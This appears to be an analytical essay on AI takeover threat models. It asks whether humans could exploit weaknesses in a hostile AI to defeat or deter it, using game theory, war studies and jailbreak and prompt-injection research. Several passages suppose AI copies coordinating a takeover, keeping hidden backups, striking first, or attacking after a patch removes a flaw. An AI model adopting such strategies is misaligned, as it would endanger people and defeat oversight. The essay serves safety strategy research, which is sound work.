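Suppose the AI has the same chance p of winning each round, and the rounds are independent. If it has to win all ten rounds, its chance is p¹⁰. If it needs to win only one of the ten, its chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. If both sides can recover, and the conflict ends when one of them is three rounds ahead, the AI's chance is 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

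| AI's chance in each round | It must win all ten | It needs one of ten | First side to get three ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 35% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If each side is equally likely to win each round, the AI's chance of winning the conflict is 0.1%, 99.9% or 50%, depending only on how losing a round affects each side.

Both claims can also be true at once. A single takeover attempt may need many steps that all have to work, but the AI, or a series of AIs, needs to succeed only once. An attempt with ten steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. The chance of at least one success is 9% over 100 attempts and 62% over 1,000. People therefore gain a lot both from making each attempt harder and from preventing hundreds more after a failure.

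Attempts are harder to count when an AI has many copies. *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* says it matters a great deal whether one copy turns hostile or all of them do at once. If a thousand copies acted together, they would make one strong attempt instead of many weak ones. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* similarly separates an AI that could take over alone from a group that could do so only by coordinating. A coordinated takeover is harder to avoid, because people would probably rely on other AIs to stop a lone attacker, and those AIs might join it.

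### Wars that weaker sides won

A weaker side can win a war without destroying its opponent if it can make the opponent give up. Arreguín-Toft studied wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other, and weaker sides won nearly 30% of them. Weaker sides won 12% of these wars in 1800–1849 and 51% in 1950–1999, according to the French Ministry of Defence's reading note on his work, *Fiche de lecture* (2013).

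He divides strategies into direct and indirect. Direct strategies use armed forces against the enemy's ability to fight, as in a conventional invasion or the defence against one. Indirect strategies attack the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare if the side using them is weaker and usually through violence against civilians if it is stronger.

| | Both sides used the same kind of strategy | The sides used different kinds |
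|---|---|---|
| Stronger side won | 76% | 37% |
| Weaker side won | 24% | 63% |
| Average length | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the difference to time. The stronger side expects a quick victory. When the weaker side refuses the kind of fight its opponent prepared for, the war drags on, and the stronger side's public or rival leaders lose patience.

The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. Arreguín-Toft's figures imply that the sides used different kinds of strategy in only about 22 of 170 wars, so the 63% is roughly 14 victories for the weaker side. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from a little over 40% to about 80%. Weaker sides also won about 36 wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, so using a different kind can't explain most of their victories. Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses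 for the stronger side. And a side with no hope may give in before a war starts, and the data would then omit its defeat.

These results are even harder to apply to people resisting a stronger AI. According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrillas need somewhere safe to hide, a population that supports them, and an enemy that shows some restraint. People would have popular support and might find hiding places beyond the reach of cameras and networks, but they could not count on the AI to show restraint. In the Murid War of 1830–1859, the Russian army overcame fighters in the Caucasus by cutting down the forests that protected them.

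The political pressure that wore down the strong states may also be missing, since an AI need not answer to voters or rival leaders. The United States could leave Vietnam and carry on much as before, whereas an AI fighting for the computers and electricity it runs on might have nowhere to withdraw to. Arreguín-Toft also measures strength by population and number of soldiers. The weaker sides in his data could think of new strategies about as well as their opponents, but people facing a much more capable AI might not be able to.

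The comparison fits better if the AI is the weaker side. It could hide on ordinary computers whose owners unknowingly supply its electricity. People would hesitate to shut down networks they depend on, and support for a long shutdown could fade. The AI would then benefit from delay, and people would have to keep their resolve.

### When both sides can lose

Exploitability has its exact meaning only in two-player zero-sum games. A war is not zero-sum, because it destroys things that both sides value. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives an example in which each side chooses between limited and total war. The first number in each cell is the AI's result, and the second is humanity's.

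| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI fights a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **The AI fights a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If both sides choose total war, each gets a quarter of what it would have had if both had chosen limited war. If people fight a limited war, the AI does best by doing the same, which gives it 0.4. Switching to total war would cut people's result from 0.4 to 0, but it would also cut the AI's own to 0.3. In a two-player zero-sum game, the reply that earns the most always does the most damage. Here the two replies differ, so how much an opponent can win and how much it can make people lose are separate questions with different answers.

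The game also has no single value from which to measure a shortfall, because it has two Nash equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. In one, both sides fight a limited war and get 0.4 each. In the other, both fight a total war and get 0.1 each. A side that fights a limited war can get 0 if the other chooses total war, so equilibrium play no longer guarantees a minimum result.

Researchers do have a broader measure for such games. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) defines total exploitability by adding up how much each player could gain by changing policy alone:

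**total exploitability = Σ (best result player i could get by changing alone − player i's current result)**

This measure is 0 when both sides fight a limited war and also when both fight a total war, because in each case neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes another substitute that is also 0 at every equilibrium. A score of 0 on such measures means that no player has a reason to change strategy alone, but everyone can still be doing badly.

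### More than two players

With more than two players, an equilibrium policy may not protect the player who follows it, even when gains and losses add up to zero. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) illustrates this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. If three players use a clock face as the ring, 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form an equilibrium, but so do 1, 5 and 9, or 2, 6 and 10. If each player follows a different one of these equilibria, they could pick 12, 1 and 2 and end up crowded together.

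Brown and Sandholm faced this problem when they built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit poker. With six players, an equilibrium policy lacks the guarantee it has in two-player poker, and their training method might not reach an equilibrium anyway. They instead aimed for a program that consistently beat top professionals in practice.

Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself and searched for better moves during each hand. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at the time. Pluribus then played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each day against five players from a pool of 13 professionals. After an adjustment for luck, it won by 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a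 standard error of 15.

Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents, so a weakness found on the first day would still have been there on the last day. The professionals could also track each opponent's habits, because every player kept the same alias throughout. Brown and Sandholm take Pluribus's fairly steady results as a sign that the professionals found no weakness they could exploit. This is only modest evidence, because the margins of error are wide and nobody trained a program to beat Pluribus, as researchers did to beat KataGo.

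The test also left out alliances. The professionals did not know who else was taking part, and the copies of Pluribus could not deliberately work together because they had no information about their opponents' identities. Two players who secretly shared their cards could take money from a third, even one who played an equilibrium policy. An equilibrium protects only against players who change their policies one at a time. In a conflict, several countries could combine against an AI, or the AI could recruit some people against the others. Either side could then lose even without a flaw like KataGo's.

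### Why two sides would fight at all

If a war would leave both sides worse off, they have good reason to agree on a settlement instead. The political scientist James Fearon asks what stops them in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He imagines two sides dividing $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. More generally, let p be side A's chance of victory, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. Both prefer a settlement to war if A's share is

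**more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B**

This range always exists when both sides would suffer losses in a war, the prize can be divided, neither side enjoys gambling and both agree on p. Fearon finds two main reasons why reasonable parties might still fight.

The first is private information that a side has a motive to hide or distort. Suppose people have a secret exploit and put their chance of winning at 70%, while the AI, unaware of the exploit, puts its own at 80%. People will want more than $50 and the AI more than $60, so no split of $100 satisfies both. Revealing the exploit could correct the AI's estimate, but the AI could then repair the weakness. Fearon describes a similar problem before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff expected an even chance if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not explain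 its plans to the Russians without making the plans less likely to work.

The second reason is that neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to punish a betrayal later, as people who deal with each other repeatedly often can, because he would already be dead.

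A large advantage for whoever strikes first has the same effect. If either side would win 75% of the time by attacking first and 25% by waiting, each would need more than $55 to leave the other alone, and the two amounts again add up to more than $100. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible agreements and makes other problems harder to solve.

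### Goldstein's application to AI

Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's problems would be unusually severe between AI and humanity. People can't work out an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores, there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could win. AIs are also likely to keep getting stronger, so people could not trust them to honour today's bargain later. People might therefore attack while they still could, and an AI that expected this might attack first. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. For example, if an AI agreed to have an off switch, it would be weaker in every later negotiation.

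Goldstein also expects that a war with AIs would be hard to keep limited. Human enemies often observe limits that both sides recognise without negotiating, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits work partly because each side has something similar to lose. An AI might have no civilians whom people could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres might be inside human cities. His suggestions include measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth and giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica.

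These arguments identify reasons for war, but they don't show how likely it is. Fearon models each side as one decision-maker, whereas humanity has many governments, and an AI might exist as thousands of copies that don't all follow the same leader. Neither side might have anyone who could make a promise on behalf of the rest. On the other hand, AIs and people might be able to check each other's promises in ways that states never could, for example by inspecting an AI's code or running a copy of it.

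Goldstein also limits his argument to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He says that models of bargaining don't apply when people step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The argument from beaten game programs concerns an AI far more capable than people, but such an AI could still be only about as powerful as humanity if it had few computers and little money. Less capable AIs could also become that powerful through numbers. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with only human-level abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

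If people were as weak against an AI as ants are against people, they would have very little to bargain with. In Fearon's example of two sides dividing $100, an AI that expected to win 99% of the time and spend $1 on fighting would reject any offer below $98.

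## How much strategic weight does an exploitable weakness keep?

An AI that was nearly certain to win a war would have little reason to bargain, so even a small chance that people could stop it might change what it did. An estimate of that chance is the product of four probabilities, one for each meaning of "exploitable":

**chance of a decisive exploit = P(a weakness exists) × P(people find it in time | it exists) × P(they can use it | they found it) × P(it decides the conflict | they use it)**

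The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps went well. Values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.0324, or about 3%. These are only illustrations, because nobody has measured any of the four, and other defensible values give very different totals:

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
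| People find it in time | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| They can use it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| It decides the conflict | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Decisive exploit** | **0.1%** | **3.2%** | **28%** |

Much of the public argument is about whether advanced AIs will have weaknesses at all. Raising the probability that they will from 0.9 to 1 would increase the middle estimate only from 3.2% to 3.6%. Doubling the probability of finding a weakness in time would increase the estimate to 6.5%.

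The later probabilities are conditional, and forgetting this makes them easy to overestimate. Developers also find and repair the weaknesses that people find most easily, so a known weakness may be harder to use than a typical one.

### More than one weakness

A very capable AI could have many weaknesses. If each had an independent 3.24% chance of proving decisive, the chance that at least one of n weaknesses would prove decisive is 1 − (1 − 0.0324)ⁿ. That estimate is probably too high, because one obstacle can block every exploit at once. People might have no way to reach the AI's computers, or the AI might have so many backups that no single success would matter.

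Suppose that each weakness has its own 0.27 chance (0.9 × 0.3) of existing and coming to light, but that the last two probabilities (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) are shared, so that people can use all the weaknesses decisively or none of them. Then

**chance with shared obstacles = 0.12 × (1 − 0.73ⁿ)**

| Number of weaknesses | Independent | Shared obstacles | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
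| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 15% | 9.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 28% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 48% | 12% | 3.2% |

With shared obstacles, the total can never pass 12%, however many weaknesses people find.

Tests of language models suggest that some weaknesses have a common cause. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people planted instructions in emails, files and web pages that AI agents would read. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. If these strategies succeeded because of a single fault in how models follow instructions, fixing that fault could stop them all.

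*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the weak points of three models from the same company barely overlapped. Exploits that people had collected against one model might therefore lose much of their value against the next, even if the next model had just as many weaknesses.

### Would a far more capable AI still have weaknesses?

Casper's Achilles Heel hypothesis is the most direct argument that an extremely capable AI system could still have an exploitable weakness. Casper argues that design or training can introduce a flaw that persists over time and causes failures in unusual situations. Because the flaw hardly affects ordinary performance, a system could become extremely capable without losing it.

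One of his examples uses two envelopes. Both hold at least $8, and one holds twice as much as the other. The AI picks one, which contains some amount X, and may pay $1 to swap. If it assumes nothing about which amounts are likely, it can reason that the other envelope holds either 2X or X/2 with equal probability. That averages 1.25X, a gain of at least $2, so the AI pays the $1 and swaps. By the same reasoning, it then pays to swap back, and an opponent can collect $1 each time.

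Casper himself lists several reasons why such flaws might not last. Most are unstable by default if the AI can build a successor, because even a flawed system can often see that a successor without the flaw would do better. An AI might also overcome some flaws by learning about them, perhaps from his paper. He adds that nobody can expect a very powerful agent to follow the rules that these puzzles depend on, since an AI that wanted the money in the envelopes could take both.

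KataGo's flaw, by contrast, was in how the network judged board positions, and no general principle of good reasoning would have exposed it. KataGo's developers knew exactly what was wrong and still couldn't reliably remove it. Casper's hypothesis may therefore be more plausible for errors of perception like this one than for the errors of logic he discusses.

Adam Gleave, whose team found the Go exploits, expects that if robustness is achievable in practice, transformative AI systems will eventually improve themselves until they have it. That might leave only a short period in which an AI is dangerous and deceptive but still exploitable. Gleave thinks exploits could still give early warning during that period, for instance if people tricked an AI into admitting that it had already broken into a server.

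In March 2023, his organisation published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which gives a 20% chance that researchers solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. The paper counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if people can still exploit them for smaller gains.

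By those figures, the first such AIs have an 80% chance of being seriously exploitable, and their distant successors have a 35% chance. Using these in place of 0.9 would change the 3.2% estimate to 2.9% for the early systems and 1.3% for the later ones. This substitution is only approximate, because a flaw that can cause a catastrophe isn't necessarily one that would stop a hostile AI.

The argument that AI will eventually become hard to exploit rests on money, automated research and the history of codes. For decades, code-breakers defeated almost every new cipher. The American encryption standard of 1975 was broken by 1999, but experts still believe that its replacement, adopted in 2001, is secure in practice. AI might also become secure if there are defences that are hard to discover but, once found, very hard to break.

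The counterargument is that better AI also helps attackers, so the balance might never shift toward defenders. People are intelligent and evolved among others who tried to deceive them, yet cults still persuade some of them to give up their possessions and even their lives.

### Does making models larger remove their worst failures?

Until 2024, few researchers had tested how a language model's size affects its resistance to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to sort texts into two classes. They then added short strings of characters to the texts, chosen to change the models' answers.

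On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model did worse than another despite being more than 50 times its size. Larger models were more reliably robust in a test where all the models had received safety training.

Howe and colleagues also trained models to resist the attacks. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained, as in the Go experiments. But the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so they think the defender might eventually have the advantage if models become large enough.

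Other tests also show that larger models aren't reliably harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that rates the quality of answers and found that the middle one was generally the hardest to fool. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steadier trend in image models, with the attack success rate falling by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. But most of those attacks were general distortions, such as random noise or shapes laid over the picture, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would do against an opponent who had searched for its particular weaknesses.

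The amount of computing an attack needs matters too. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much an attacker needs to jailbreak a model, or make it break its developer's safety rules. An attack that uses the model's internal weights needed 20 times as much computing against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. The larger model is 14 times the size and takes about 14 times as much computing to run, so most of the increase probably comes from its size rather than better resistance. A simpler attack, which needs little computing and wraps the request in ready-made disguises, needed only 2.8 times as much against the larger model and still worked on 94% of requests within ten tries.

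One large study suggests that people will find it harder to exploit AIs more capable than they are. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to talk other models into breaking their rules, in more than 600 pairings. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target scored higher than the attacker on a broad knowledge test. The researchers predict that human attackers, whose ability stays fixed, will become less effective as models improve.

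This suggests that people would struggle to outwit a far more capable AI in conversation. It is weaker evidence about exploits like the one in Go, where a program that lost to novices beat KataGo, because the attackers in the study imitated human persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated searches can find strange but effective inputs that human testers miss. More capable models also made better attackers, so people with strong AI tools might keep up for longer.

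In tests of the leading models, deliberate work on safeguards has mattered more than general ability. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Within six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which he attributes to engineering effort. His employer, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still found a way to jailbreak every system it had tested by then, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

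Models from different developers still varied widely in 2026 in how well they resisted attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. FAR AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Passing one set of tests doesn't make a model secure in general. A month earlier, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* had found that automated attacks could break Fable 5 on other kinds of request.

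This evidence suggests that the first probability is high today, but the second may be falling. Every model seems to have weaknesses, and finding them takes much more work when a developer has tried hard to remove them. A hostile AI would have an even stronger reason to remove its own. Most of these tests also measured whether a model would do something forbidden for a user, and an AI that had stopped taking requests would give people fewer ways to exploit it.

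### Does more time to think help?

A model can also use more computation to answer by reasoning for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while planted text tried to make it answer 42. In many such tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained it against the attack.

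Longer reasoning improved resistance less reliably when the rules were vague. If a model has to refuse "harmful" requests, an attacker can look for wording that isn't clearly harmful, and thinking longer didn't always help the model resist. Zaremba and colleagues also describe attacks that get a model to think less.

Later work found further limits to extra reasoning as a defense. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that it helps most when the model is already fairly robust, and explains this by how closely the attack resembles the model's training data. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models easier to attack when the attacker could read the reasoning.

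KataGo fits the same pattern, because its longer searches still relied on the same faulty network. More thinking time probably protects an AI best against tricks it can recognise on closer examination, and much less against a blind spot that also distorts that examination.

### A weapon that may work only once

Exploiting a weakness shows the other side that it exists. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies this problem for governments that know of a secret flaw in a rival's computers. The rival may repair the flaw if they use it now, but may also find and repair it while they wait for a more important occasion.

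Their model describes an exploit by two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't. The stakes vary from year to year, and the owner uses the exploit only when they reach some threshold T. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, G the average stakes in those years, and w the value today of a gain one year from now. The exploit is then worth

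**V = q · G / [(1 − w · P) + q · w · (P − S)]**

The numerator is the average gain per year while the exploit lasts. The denominator accounts for the chance of losing the exploit, either while waiting (the first term) or by using it (the second). The best threshold maximizes V.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets each year's stakes at 1 to 6. If w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, an owner who waits for a 3 or higher uses the exploit in two-thirds of years and gains an average of 4.5 per use, so V = 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 5.8. Using it every year is worth about 5.5. Saving it for a 6 is worth only about 2.9, because the exploit may stop working before a 6 comes up.

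An exploit against a hostile AI might have a Stealth of zero if the AI repaired itself after the first attack. One use of the exploit would also matter far more than the others, because there would be no takeover attempt in most years. The table shows the lowest roll that justifies using such an exploit, first with ordinary stakes and then with stakes that double at each step.

| Chance that the exploit survives a year unused | Stakes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
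|---|---|---|
| 30% | Any roll | 3 or higher |
| 80% | 3 or higher | 5 or higher |
| 100% | 5 or higher | Only a 6 |

Saving an exploit for later makes sense if it will keep working and one occasion matters more than all the others. A weakness in an AI may not last, because developers update their systems often. If they released a new version every month, and each had a 10% chance of removing the flaw, the exploit would have only a 28% chance of surviving a year. People would do better to use such an exploit early, perhaps to expose an AI that was still preparing, than to save it for a final battle.

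The comparison is limited because the exploit's owner in Axelrod and Iliev's model can always choose whether to act, even though the owner doesn't control the stakes. A hostile AI would choose when to attack, and might do so just after an update had fixed the weakness. Even with 80% Persistence per year, an exploit has only a 33% chance of still working after five years.

Even an excellent exploit can achieve less than its owner hoped. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked an Iranian nuclear plant, used four previously unknown software flaws and went undetected for 17 months. It disabled 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, and Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed the programme by about six months. These effects were modest compared with what it takes to decide an open-ended conflict.

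### Reveal it or keep it secret?

People who found an exploit would also have to decide whether to tell the AI. Green and Long (2017) describe the same dilemma for military secrets in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A secret weapon can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it, but an enemy who learns how it works may find a countermeasure. Claiming to have a secret weapon without explaining how it works may also fail, because the enemy can dismiss the claim as a bluff.

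During the 1960s, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who did make them quieter, and the United States needed years to recover part of its lost tracking ability.

Green and Long suggest that a government should lean towards secrecy if it has nothing else that could do the same job and the enemy could easily counter the capability. It can more safely reveal a capability that it could replace and that the enemy would struggle to counter. In their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they find that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal capabilities under those conditions.

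These tests would help sort exploits against AI by how much value they keep once revealed. If a filter could block an exploit within a day, revealing it would waste it. But anyone can read how the cyclic attack works, and researchers could still find a new version after each attempted repair. People could reveal a weakness that hard to fix and keep much of its value, if they had time to adapt the attack before they needed it.

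A middle course is to show the effect but hide the method. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were real while allegedly feeding it false technical details. As of 1988, the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Similarly, people could defeat a copy of an AI on a sealed network and publish only the result. But the AI might not believe the result, and if it did, it would know that a flaw existed and could start looking for it.

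Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, adds that total secrecy has a practical drawback. Crews who can't practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly, and the weapon may not work at all. This is a problem for an exploit that may work only once, because testing it on the hostile AI would mean using it. Holmes also cites Henry Kissinger's description of deterrence as capability multiplied by will multiplied by belief. If the opponent doesn't believe in the exploit at all, its deterrent value is zero, however good it is.

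### How a small chance could prevent an attack

An exploit can matter even if people never use it. Let a victory be worth 1 to the AI, a defeat 0, and peace some value b in between. If p is the AI's estimate of its chance of winning, attacking is worth p on average, so it attacks only if

**p > b**

Let e be the AI's estimate of the chance that people have a decisive exploit. If the exploit would work just as often in wars the AI would otherwise win as in those it would lose, the AI's chance of winning falls from p to p × (1 − e).

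Suppose an AI has a 92% chance of winning and values peace at 0.9. Without an exploit it attacks, because 0.92 is more than 0.9. A 3% chance of a decisive exploit lowers its chance of winning to 89%, so it stays at peace. If it values peace at only 0.5, it attacks despite the possible exploit, because 0.89 is still far above 0.5.

The table shows how likely victory must otherwise be before the AI attacks:

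| Chance of a decisive exploit | If peace is worth 0.9 | If peace is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 90% | Above 50% |
| 3% | Above 92.8% | Above 51.5% |
| 10% | Never | Above 55.6% |
| 28% | Never | Above 69.4% |
| 50% | Never | Never |

A 3% chance of a decisive exploit therefore prevents an attack only if the AI's chance of winning without the exploit falls in a narrow range, between 90% and 92.8% in the first case. Below that range, the AI would have stayed at peace anyway, and above it, the AI attacks regardless. But if the chance of an exploit, e, is at least 1 − b, where b is the value of peace to the AI, even an AI otherwise certain to win gains nothing by attacking. People can reach that point by making a decisive exploit more likely or peace more valuable to the AI. If peace is worth 0.97, a 3% chance is enough.

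The calculation also assumes that defeat costs the AI everything. More generally, the threshold is

**(value of peace − value of defeat) / (value of victory − value of defeat)**

Suppose the AI values peace at 0.9. If it could keep a hidden copy that made defeat worth 0.5, the chance of winning it would need before attacking would fall from 90% to 80%, so it would attack with an 89% chance. Being able to find and remove every copy after a failed attack could therefore deter the AI more than another small exploit would.

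### Why deterrence might fail

**The AI may not know of the weakness.** Deterrence depends on what the AI believes. If the AI in the example put the chance of a decisive exploit at 1% instead of 3%, it would estimate its chance of winning at 91% and attack. The exploit might still save people in the war, but it would not have prevented it.

The error could also go the other way. An AI that had read about KataGo might reasonably suspect that it too had a flaw it couldn't see. That suspicion could deter it even if nobody had found one. People wouldn't have to do anything to maintain this deterrent, but they couldn't rely on it or easily measure it.

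**The AI may be overconfident.** It might put its chance of winning at 95% before allowing for the exploit, when the true figure is 92%. A 3% chance of an exploit would then lower its estimate only to about 92%. It would attack, although its real chance would be 89% and peace would serve it better. An error of three percentage points is enough to cancel the deterrent, and many language models have misjudged their own success by far more than that.

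**The AI may not weigh risks in this way.** An AI that wanted only complete control would place almost no value on peace, so a small exploit would not deter it. One that disliked risk might value peace highly even if it held few resources. For example, if its benefit from resources grew with their square root, it would value a guaranteed quarter of all resources as much as an even chance of getting all or none of them. An AI might also attack without comparing the options, or consist of many copies that each decided separately.

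Peace would also be worth less to an AI than it seems today if the AI expected people to find more of its weaknesses every year or to replace it soon. A public search for exploits could then lead the AI to attack sooner. That danger is greatest if people reveal the search before finding anything that would stop the AI.
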